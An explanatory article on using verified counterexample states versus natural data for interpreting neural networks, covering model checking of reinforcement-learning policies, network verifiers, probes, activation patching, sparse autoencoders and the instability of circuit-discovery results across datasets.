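# Verified counterexamples as datasets for interpreting neural networks

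## What is a verified counterexample state, and why might it help explain a network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights. Training sets those weights automatically, so reading the network's code doesn't explain why it gives a particular output. Two research fields approach this problem in different ways. In formal verification, researchers start with a precise requirement and try either to prove that the network meets it or to find an input on which it does not. In interpretability, researchers study the activations, the numbers that the network's units compute and pass on, and try to work out what information they carry and how the network uses it.

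Researchers usually run interpretability methods on natural data, meaning inputs sampled from what the network encounters in training or ordinary use. Verification tools supply inputs on which the network provably breaks a rule. Such an input proves that the network fails but, as *VeriX* (2022) points out, does not explain why. Researchers can look for the reason by examining the network's internals as it fails, but it is not yet known whether failures are more useful for this than natural data.

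### A taxi that must not run dry

In *COOL-MC*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) presented a tool that combines reinforcement learning with exact checking, and they tested it in environments including a small taxi world. The driver is a policy, a network that chooses an action in each state, and it must take passengers to their destinations before the fuel runs out. Gross and Spieker (2025) reused this world in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They described a state by the taxi's position, the passenger's position and destination, the fuel level, whether the passenger is on board, and the number of jobs done. The policy has six actions: north, east, south, west, pick up and drop.

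A specification is a precise statement of what the network must or must not do. Here it could be that the tank never runs empty, written $P(\lozenge\,\text{empty}) = 0$, meaning that the probability of eventually reaching a state with an empty tank is zero. A model checker decides whether this holds by exploring every reachable state of a formal model. For the taxi, the tool computes the policy's action in the starting state, adds the states that action can lead to, and does the same for each new state until it finds no more. The full environment model has 8,576 states. One trained policy reached 252 of them, and its probability of running out of fuel was exactly zero.

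That policy therefore has no failure to show, so this example uses an invented one. Each move burns one unit of fuel, and the taxi cannot refuel. It starts with a full tank of ten units, drives two squares to its passenger, then drives three squares east and drops the passenger off with five units left. Every state on that route is a natural state. Now suppose the same policy drives a taxi whose full tank holds only six units. (Gross and colleagues also asked how their policies would perform with other tank sizes.) The taxi reaches the passenger with four units left, which is enough for the trip, but then turns the wrong way.

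| | Natural state | Counterexample state |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | column 1, row 1 | column 1, row 1 |
| Passenger | on board | on board |
| Destination | column 4, row 1 | column 4, row 1 |
| Jobs done | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel | 8 | 4 |
| Policy's action | east | north |
| Outcome | delivers with 5 units left | runs out of fuel |

A counterexample state is a concrete input or environment state on which the network breaks its specification, or from which it goes on to break it. This definition also includes states where failure is already unavoidable. After the step north, for example, the destination is four squares away and the tank holds three units, so the trip will fail whatever the policy does. Explaining the mistake requires the state before that step.

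"Verified" means that an exact check has confirmed the violation. For the taxi, the check can be as simple as running the policy from the state and reading the fuel level. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) likewise counted a counterexample as valid if executing it violated the specification. It also reported results under a more tolerant rule, because rounding differs between machines and an input that violates the specification on one may not violate it on another.

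The check matters because many tools work on a simplified model of the system, and a violation may exist only in that model, which makes it a spurious counterexample. Gross and colleagues, for instance, could group several fuel levels and allow, at every level in the group, any action the policy takes at one of them. If a checker grouped levels four to eight for the invented taxi, it would report that a taxi with eight units of fuel might keep driving north until it runs out, which the real policy never does.

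A network that only classifies has no trajectory, so its counterexample is a single input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the standard form. The specification requires a property $\psi$ of the output $f(x)$ to hold for every input $x$ in a set $\mathcal{X}$, and a network verifier searches for an $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$ where $\psi$ fails. Usually, $\mathcal{X}$ contains every image within a small distance of one correctly classified image, and $\psi$ requires the label to stay the same.

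### What the methods take from their data

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the linear version as $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations at some layer, $W$ and $b$ are fitted in training, and $g$ turns the score into a prediction. For the taxi, a researcher would record $h$ in many states, label each state by whether the taxi will run out of fuel from there under this policy, and fit the probe to those labels. High accuracy on new states means that the layer carries the information, but not that later layers use it. The probe may also be reading something else that correlates with the label in the dataset.

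Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the one from another input and measures how the output changes. Run the taxi policy on the natural state and save its activations. Then run it on the counterexample state, overwrite one component's activation with the saved value, and see whether the policy now turns east. If it does, that value was sufficient to restore the right action. Copying in the other direction, from the failing run into the good one, tests whether the component's usual value is necessary. Barez and colleagues write the effect of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

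$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})),$$

where $\tilde{h}_S$ is the value copied in and $M$ is some score of the output, such as the gap between the policy's ratings of east and north. Patching needs pairs, ideally contrast pairs, which differ in one respect of interest and are otherwise as alike as possible. The choice of pair limits what anyone can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a positive result concerns only the difference between the two inputs. The two taxi states differ only in fuel, so patching between them could locate where fuel enters the decision. It would pass over the parts that handle the destination.

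Feature discovery starts without labels or pairs. A feature, in the working sense, is a direction or unit in activation space that stands for an understandable property. The usage is not settled: Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, preferred to define features as units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not people can understand them. A widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a large learned set. Its training minimises

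$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right],$$

where $z$ holds the weight of each entry and $D$ turns those weights back into an activation vector. The first term punishes poor reconstruction and the second punishes the use of many entries at once. The average runs over the activations in the dataset, and this is where the choice of data enters. A property that never occurs there adds nothing to the sum, so training has no use for an entry that represents it. If no taxi in the data ever runs low, a feature for low fuel may simply not appear. This method depends on variety.

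### Failures of the network and failures of the explanation

In papers that combine verification with interpretability, "counterexample" can also mean an input on which an explanation of the network fails. A common explanation is a circuit, a subset of the network's components said to carry out a given task. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces what the full network does. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the outputs of the circuit and the full network to stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of each other for every input in a continuous region. An input that breaks this condition is a counterexample to the circuit, even if the full network handles that input correctly. Similarly, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for slight rewordings of a sentence that change the features a sparse autoencoder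 identifies in a language model.

These two kinds of failure can occur together or separately. At the counterexample state, the explanation "the policy drives towards the destination" is wrong and the network violates its specification. The amended explanation "the policy drives towards the destination, except that below five units of fuel it turns north" is correct at that state, but the taxi still runs out of fuel. If the policy drives a pointless loop on a later job and still delivers, both explanations are wrong but the network meets its specification. A counterexample state, as defined for the taxi, is always one where the network violates its specification, whether or not an explanation also fails there.

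### The case for counterexamples

Ordinary sampling finds few rare failures. If a policy fails in one state out of ten thousand, a researcher needs about ten thousand natural states for each failure. A search aimed at violations can keep producing them as long as more exist and the computing budget lasts. In the invented taxi world, the policy with the large tank never reaches its passenger with four units left, so no amount of ordinary driving data contains the mistake. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, similarly reports that when a model's decision rule is deep, random queries meant to recover it often miss its informative branches.

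Verification can also label states more accurately than simulation. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of policies that schedule bridge maintenance, reports a bridge failure probability of 3.55% for one trained policy, which is exact for the modelled environment rather than estimated from simulated runs. Estimates are easily wrong when failures are rare. A state with a 1% chance of disaster will produce no disasters in 100 simulated runs about 37% of the time. A researcher who labels by simulation will then call the state safe, and a probe fitted to such labels will reproduce the error.

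Counterexample states can also help reveal when a probe relies on a shortcut. In ordinary driving, fuel falls as the taxi completes jobs, so a probe for "low fuel" could read the job counter instead and still score well. The counterexample state combines low fuel with no jobs done, so the two readings give different answers. A similar problem occurs in serious applications. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, found that a trained policy relied mostly on the patient's earlier doses and much less on the patient's changing condition, a weakness that standard evaluation did not reveal. This case is better evidence of the shortcut than of the value of collecting violations, because Gross found it by combining model checking with measures of which inputs drive the decisions, and the policy had optimal survival probability in the model.

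Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) argue in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that the internal states a patching experiment reaches determine which candidate mechanisms it can tell apart. This limit is set before anyone looks at an output. If two accounts of a network agree on every natural state, more natural data cannot distinguish them. Inputs on which the network misbehaves are an obvious place to look for states where the two accounts disagree.

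### The case for natural data

Most people who ask how a network works want to know what it does in use, and natural data is a sample of that use. According to *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026), using existing datasets to study neurons gives results that have a direct interpretation for the task, but these datasets can miss important regions of the input space.

A verified counterexample can be genuine and still be of little use for interpreting a network. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a test on networks that recognise handwritten digits, using a specification that required a minimum confidence whenever the network chose a given digit. The counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked close to the original dataset. They became more meaningful once the specification also required inputs to resemble real digits, as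 judged by an autoencoder trained on the data. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) reports a similar pattern in decision-tree models that predict sideways ground movement in earthquakes. Every counterexample held up when replayed on the real model, but the ones analysed lay at the edges of the data, where the model had few examples to learn from. Studying such points shows how the model extrapolates, but may reveal little about how it handles inputs that are well represented in its training data.

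An unusual input may also activate parts of the network that are normally silent, and an explanation built on it would then describe mechanisms that the network rarely uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives a small example involving patches. One coordinate of an activation differs between two inputs but has no effect downstream. A second can change the output but is normally dormant, and a third produces the difference in output in the unmodified network. A patch can copy the information from the first coordinate into the second, changing the output as the researcher predicted without involving the third. The example is about interventions, and unusual inputs need not cause the same problem. Still, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a copied value may be incompatible with its new context, and the risk presumably grows as the two inputs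 become less alike.

Finally, the search can produce a selection effect, which is a pattern that comes from how the items in a dataset were chosen. For example, if a tool always tries low fuel levels first, the taxi failures it finds will share a low fuel level, even if the policy fails just as often on a full tank for some other reason. A probe or an autoencoder will pick up that pattern as readily as one that comes from the policy.

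### What would settle it

A direct test would apply the same interpretability method to the same network, studying the same property, once with verified counterexamples and once with natural states. The two sets of inputs would be matched in number and in everything else that can be matched. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done this for probes, activation patching or feature discovery.

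The existing evidence is indirect, because each study lacks some part of that design. Gross and Spieker examined a policy's neurons on states chosen by a model checker, but the specification holds for those states, and they did not compare them with natural states. *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025) compares sources of inputs and argues that a verifier yields more varied failures than a simple gradient-based attack, but it uses those failures to train networks and does not explain any network. Ladner and Althoff trained one sparse autoencoder under standard, attack-based and verification-based regimes, but the last two target the gap between the autoencoder and the language model, which is a failure of the explanation, not of the language model.

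The closest work is by Hadad and colleagues, who ran two versions of a circuit-finding algorithm on image networks. One version tested each candidate circuit on sampled inputs, and the other used a verifier to test it over a whole region of inputs. On each of four datasets, fewer than half of the circuits from the sampling version stayed faithful to the network across the region, while all those from the verified version did. The verified version's perfect score was guaranteed, because it accepts a circuit only if the circuit passes that same test. The sampling version's low scores are the informative result. They reflect inputs on which the circuit and the network disagree, whether or not the network's output is wrong.

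## How much do interpretability findings depend on the data they are drawn from?

Suppose a researcher finds one circuit in the taxi policy on natural states and another on counterexample states. The policy may compute its actions differently in the two sets of states. For example, a component that has no effect when the tank is full may influence the policy's actions when fuel runs low. But the policy may also carry out the same computation in both sets, with the difference coming only from the interpretability method. A comparison between counterexamples and natural data means little unless researchers can tell these two cases apart.

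### Explanations that changed with the dataset

To find out what a neuron represents, researchers often collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to questions about what a song means. Among passages from Wikipedia, it responded most to sentences that began with dates and described events. Among sentences from novels, it responded most to descriptions of people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each dataset on its own would have supported a different confident label for the neuron.

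Two annotators then judged groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or randomly drawn. Both saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 groups from neurons but in only 4 of the 29 random groups, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets, and random directions in activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 27 of 33 groups. A clear pattern in the top-activating sentences is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a neuron for anything in particular.

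Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space, where similar sentences lie close together and each dataset fills its own region. The sentences in a dataset that lie furthest along any given direction therefore tend to be neighbours, and so to resemble one another. Some patterns were real, but only within one dataset. For 27% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common in the novels as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed the same pattern in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages.

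Image networks have the same problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier with the same methods on two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. One method labels each neuron with the concept that best matches its strong activations. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two collections. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. A neuron could respond to both concepts, but the score for the other collection's label usually fell below the method's threshold.

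Another of their tests is more relevant to probes, because it fits a direction in activation space to each concept, much as a linear probe does. For 32 concepts, the directions from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet the directions detected their concepts reasonably well. Two probes for the same property can therefore both be accurate even if their directions are almost unrelated. If a probe fitted to counterexamples differs from one fitted to natural states, that alone does not show that the network represents the property differently in the two kinds of data.

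Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections' contents explain the disagreement. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's explanation of the class "corn field" includes dogs. They recommend explaining a network with data similar to its training data, which favours natural data. They also warn that an explanation applies only to images like those it was drawn from, so an explanation from natural data may not hold at a counterexample that looks unusual.

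In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed that an explanation can fit a model well on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. They trained small language models to close brackets in the right order, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. One layer of each model locates the earlier bracket that needs closing. The researchers simplified this layer by keeping only the main directions of variation in its activations on 1,000 training sequences. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it. They found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

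A second simplification used no data and restricted the layer to one bracket. The simplified model matched the original except on nesting deeper than in the training data, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. Anyone relying on the simplified model would therefore have underestimated how often the original makes mistakes. This is a problem for studying failures, because the simplified model matched the original least closely in the one test where the original often went wrong.

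### What an average hides

Many interpretability results are averages over a dataset, and an average can be wrong about most of the inputs in it. Suppose that overwriting one activation lowers the taxi policy's preference for the correct move by 0.1 in 90% of states, and raises it by 2 in the other 10%. The mean effect is

$$0.9 \times (-0.1) + 0.1 \times 2 = +0.11.$$

A researcher who reports only the mean will say that the intervention helps, although it does harm in nine states out of ten.

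The answer also depends on the mix of states. If a share $p$ of the dataset belongs to the group with the large effect, the mean is $-0.1 + 2.1p$. It is negative when $p$ is below about 4.8%, and it reaches +0.95 in a set of counterexamples where half the states belong to that group. Each mean is correct for its dataset, and the network is the same in every case. Chance also matters in small samples. A random sample of 20 states will miss the rare group entirely about 12% of the time, and the mean will then be -0.1. Plotting the effect in every state would show both groups. Hadad and colleagues instead avoided the average by testing circuits on the worst case in a region.

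Effects also vary between inputs in real networks, though the measured spread is smaller than in the taxi example, where the standard deviation is almost six times the mean. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on one input at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. With a popular gradient-based approximation, which is much faster, it often exceeded the mean. So a good part of the variation researchers see in practice comes from the approximation rather than the network.

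### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, directly tested whether circuits that differ with the data reflect different mechanisms. In their copying task, a language model receives a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and must output D. The rule is the same for any words, and the researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training text. They used four bands of word frequency and a control set that followed natural frequencies, with three separate samples of each. They repeated this on five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

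Their search algorithm starts with every connection between the model's components and removes each one that it can corrupt without changing the output much. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in either. The overlap is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections. The last two columns of the table show the results of a further test, in which the researchers added connections specific to one band to a set shared by all bands.

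| Pythia model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy gained on the same band | Accuracy gained on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. Connections found in all five conditions made up 65.5% of the total in the smallest model but only 15.4% in the largest. On this evidence alone, larger models seem to use partly separate circuits for rare and common words.

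The tests of function contradict that reading. Adding the connections specific to rare words helped almost equally in every band, but it should have helped mostly with rare words if those connections handled them. A broader core, the connections present in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all four models above 70M parameters. In those models, the researchers also copied internal activations from a run on one band into a run on another. The output followed the run that supplied the activations at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both runs came from the same band.

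Makou and colleagues attribute the differences in structure to redundancy. When several routes in a network do the same job, the search has to keep some and discard others, and small differences in the inputs can change which ones it keeps. Repeated searches support this explanation, since 87% to 93% of the connections specific to one band turned up in only one of the three samples.

Whether any of this is visible depends on how one tests the circuit. Suppose a circuit includes one of the 40 outgoing connections of an attention head, a component that moves information between words. In edge-level evaluation, only that connection carries its normal signal, while the other 39 carry signals from a corrupted input. In source-level evaluation, which most circuit studies use, all 40 carry their normal signal because the head belongs to the circuit. Source-level evaluation therefore treats two circuits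 that select different connections from the same heads as almost the same circuit.

In the 1.4B model, the connections common to all five conditions reached an accuracy of about 0.12 in edge-level evaluation and about 0.97 in source-level evaluation. Adding the band-specific connections can hardly improve on 0.97, so a researcher could not use source-level evaluation to check whether those connections help with one band or all of them.

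A test that cannot detect specialisation would also have produced this result. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models in which a single cue word determines whether the model should copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six of these models, disabling one group of components damaged copying but not recall, and disabling another group did the reverse. The circuits for copying and recall had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same task. Connections specific to one task did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

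Word frequency did make some difference to the Pythia models themselves. They settled on an answer after 78% to 90% of their layers for rare words, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. The extracted circuits reproduced this difference, each settling on its answers at nearly the same depth as the full model. The study leaves open whether the models specialise at a finer level, such as in single features inside a component.

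The evidence that difficult inputs, which many counterexamples presumably are, yield more general circuits is mixed. In the 1.4B model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits from more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of what the others needed. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with a subject-verb agreement task, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The main finding, that connections specific to one frequency band were 94% to 99% as useful in the others, held up better.

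### When the prompt changes form

Changing a prompt's structure may affect the network more than changing its words. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The prompts followed several templates, and their circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap between them. The researchers conclude that the model really uses different circuits for different templates. Because the number of templates is unlimited, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task.

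Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) report a similar split in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They studied how models work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In GPT-2 small, the circuits varied mainly with the order of the names, while in Google's Gemma they depended on finer details of the prompt.

The Pythia study makes these results harder to interpret because it found circuits that were interchangeable despite low overlap. Wu and colleagues do report one case that does not rely on overlap, in which a circuit extracted from one prompt to promote plural verbs promoted singular verbs on another. Testing each template's circuit on all the other templates would provide stronger evidence.

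Other measurements suggest that wording has a smaller effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies language models that grade text, reports that rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as using a different sample of the data. Renaming the prompt's field labels as well lowered the overlap between circuits by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts and 0.79 between circuits from newly generated datasets. The average fell to 0.56 when they resampled a single dataset with replacement, which repeats some prompts and leaves others out. These three averages are not strictly comparable, because the paraphrasing test covered only two of their three tasks. Still, a circuit that shifts this much between resamples of one dataset will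 also shift between natural states and counterexamples, even if the network processes both in the same way.

Some of this instability is avoidable. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000. Circuits from different samples generally agreed at least as well with a better way of scoring connections as with the standard method. The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of data. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two automated methods to the same models and tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks.

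How much a circuit varies across examples also depends on how finely it is described. When Li and Subramani built circuits from whole components, a typical example's circuit drew 88.6% of its parts from a set that recurred in at least half of the examples. With individual neurons, the figure was 3.9%. The component circuits were more stable but much less specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own component circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's. A circuit that looks the same on counterexamples and natural states may therefore be too coarse to show a difference.

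Some inputs also distort the score itself. Wu and colleagues measure a circuit's unfaithfulness on one input as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|,$$

where $Q$ is the change in output between a corrupted and a clean version of the input. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the score is 20, which looks disastrous even though the two differ by only 0.2. They found that most extreme scores came from such small denominators. Counterexamples could cause the same trouble, because a verifier may return an input that only just breaks the specification and whose output barely differs from that of its natural neighbour. Outputs at the top of their range cause a different problem. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes patching experiments in which the outcome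 was already at its ceiling. The measured effects then changed sign erratically, and nothing warned the researcher that the test had failed.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and ran a standard analysis. They found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The equivalent test in interpretability is to apply a method to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any explanation the method returns can't be describing something the network learned.

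The paper describes such a test for probes that read BERT's activations and predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. Probes that predicted parts of speech beat the random copies significantly only on the middle layers. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is present in the words themselves and remains after they pass through random layers.

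A probe on counterexamples could mislead in the same way. The taxi's fuel level is part of the policy's input, so even an untrained network may preserve enough of it for a probe to separate low-fuel failures from ordinary states. High accuracy would then reflect how the two sets of states differ and be little evidence of what the policy learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that an explanation always concerns both a network and a distribution of inputs, and that researchers should state which distribution. On this view, findings from natural data and from counterexamples need not agree, because they concern different distributions.

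The paper also shows that some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Take a network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping only A reproduces the output on both inputs, and so does keeping only B, so comparing outputs cannot show which unit the network relies on. Intervening on the units resolves the ambiguity. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the explanation that only B matters predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters, which leaves the correct explanation, that both units matter. Adding counterexamples would not have helped, because the dataset already contained every possible input.

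## How are counterexample states produced, and what does each method guarantee?

An explanation of a network can change with the dataset even if the network doesn't, so anyone who studies a network on its failures needs to know how those failures got into the dataset. Every tool that finds violations also selects among them, and model checkers, network verifiers, fuzzers and trained adversaries do this in different ways. They differ just as much in what they prove by finding a violation or finding none.

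### Model checking a policy

As in the taxi example, the model checker works outwards from the starting state and follows only the actions the policy chooses. When an action has random outcomes, it also records their probabilities. Because the policy chooses every action, the result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. *COOL-MC* builds this chain and passes it to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, which computes how likely the specification is to hold.

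To find the violating states, a researcher needs a value for each state. Suppose the specification forbids certain unsafe states, and let $x_s$ be the probability of eventually reaching one from state $s$ under this policy. It is 1 if $s$ is itself unsafe and 0 if no path from $s$ leads to an unsafe state. Otherwise,

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{s'},$$

where $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. Storm solves such equations over the whole chain, up to a small numerical error. Every state with a positive $x_s$ lies on some route to failure.

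A policy can fail from a state without having made a mistake there. Gross, Jansen and colleagues tested a policy that crosses a slippery frozen lake, a grid where a move goes as intended only a third of the time. The policy fell into the water with probability 0.18, always from the same square, where it chose "left". In the standard layout of this lake, that square lies between two holes. Moving left risks falling into one of them, while moving up or down risks slipping into either, so "left" is as safe as any choice. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, computed that no policy reaches the goal on such a lake with a probability above 0.822, so the trained policy's falls were almost entirely due to chance.

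A researcher can find mistakes by using Storm to compute the best actions in every state of the environment and comparing them with the policy's choices. Gross did this for small networks whose weights a language model had written directly. Two of the taxi networks chose a best action in only 39% of states, yet completed both their jobs with probability 1 because their errors were in states where they did no harm. Another network chose a best action in 98.4% of states but was certain to break a rule about keeping fuel in reserve. For these networks, a dataset of mistakes would differ greatly from a dataset of violations.

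Model checking gives an exact answer whether the specification holds or fails, but only for the modelled environment. In the sepsis study described earlier, the environment model's probabilities come from hospital records for 2001 to 2012, and Gross warns that policies verified on this model may not transfer to real clinics.

The network can be large, because the tool only uses it to get actions. The sepsis policy had four layers of 512 neurons, and *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same procedure to language models. The number of states is a much tighter limit. In a collision-avoidance task on a 10 by 10 grid, the full environment had about 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory. The policy's chain had 29 million transitions, which Storm could handle on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, although building the chain took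 52 minutes. On a 12 by 12 grid, even the policy's chain was too large, with about three million states. The policy must also be memoryless, meaning that its action depends only on the current state.

The resulting dataset contains only states that the policy reaches from the chosen start, and the tool stops exploring once the specification's outcome is clear. Six of Gross's taxi networks completed two jobs with probability 1, but two of the six never completed a third. A search based on the two-job goal could not find these failures because they came after the second job. Each state appears once in the chain, however often the policy visits it. Every state after a fatal mistake also leads to failure, so one mistake can fill the dataset with near copies of the same problem.

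### Network verifiers

A network verifier takes a region of inputs and a specification, and returns a proof that the specification holds throughout the region, an input that violates it, or no answer if time runs out. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the best tools had converged on bounding the network's output with linear functions and splitting the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose.

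A tiny network shows how this works. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one input $x$ between -1 and 1 and a safety margin

$$m(x) = 0.1 + \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5),$$

where a negative margin would be a violation. The margin never actually drops below 0.1, but the verifier has to prove it. It can replace the first ReLU with 0, which is never too high, and the second with the line $0.25(x+1)$, which is never too low. This gives

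$$m(x) \geq -0.15 - 0.25x,$$

which reaches -0.4 at $x = 1$. The bound allows a violation there, so the verifier runs the real network at $x = 1$ and gets a margin of 0.6. The counterexample is spurious. Choosing a better line for the first ReLU raises the bound only to -0.15.

The verifier therefore splits the region at $x = 0$. For negative $x$, both ReLUs output zero and the margin is 0.1. For positive $x$, the first ReLU outputs $x$, and a tighter line for the second gives $m(x) \geq 0.1 + 0.5x$. Both halves are safe, which completes the proof. In a larger network, each ReLU that may be on in one part of the region and off in another can double the number of cases, so verifiers work best on small regions and modestly sized networks. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses spurious counterexamples like the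 one at $x = 1$ to decide which split to make next.

A reported violation is much easier to check than a proof of safety. When tools disagreed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the tool reporting a violation had to supply a counterexample that held up when the organisers replayed it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists 437 results from one tool that were wrong or lacked a counterexample, and describes requiring checkable proofs of safety as a longer-term goal. A dataset of failures built with a faulty verifier may therefore miss some violations, but replaying each counterexample keeps false ones out.

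The inputs a verifier returns depend heavily on the regions the researcher chose, which usually surround a few correctly classified examples. The search also stops at the first violation in a region, and which one it finds first depends on the algorithm. A linear function over a box-shaped region reaches its minimum at a corner, so candidates taken from a linear bound tend to change every pixel by the maximum amount allowed. Few natural images would differ from the original in this way. Regions where the verifier runs out of time contribute no counterexamples, even if they contain violations.

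Mapping whole unsafe regions is one way to get a broader sample of counterexamples. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) tests this on networks trained to certify that a control system is safe. On a pendulum task, training with counterexamples from mapped regions took an average of 1,563 iterations to produce a verified certificate, compared with 1,934 with randomly sampled counterexamples, and the number varied much less between runs. The experiment concerns training, but it suggests that some sets of genuine counterexamples are more informative than others.

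The taxi's failure took several decisions, but a verifier checks one. Researchers also verify networks that steer physical systems over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition devoted to this problem.

### Abstraction refinement

Some policies have too many possible states for a model checker to visit one by one. For these, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement starts with a crude model of the system and adds detail only where the model produces a counterexample that cannot occur in the real system.

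The crude model groups states by a few yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, such as "the taxi has at most eight units of fuel". A group permits every step that any state in it permits, so the model contains every real path, along with some that the real system cannot take. If no path in the model leads to failure, the real system is safe. If one does, the tool looks for a real path that matches it. If it finds one, the system is unsafe. Otherwise the path is a spurious counterexample, and the tool adds predicates to rule it out and tries again.

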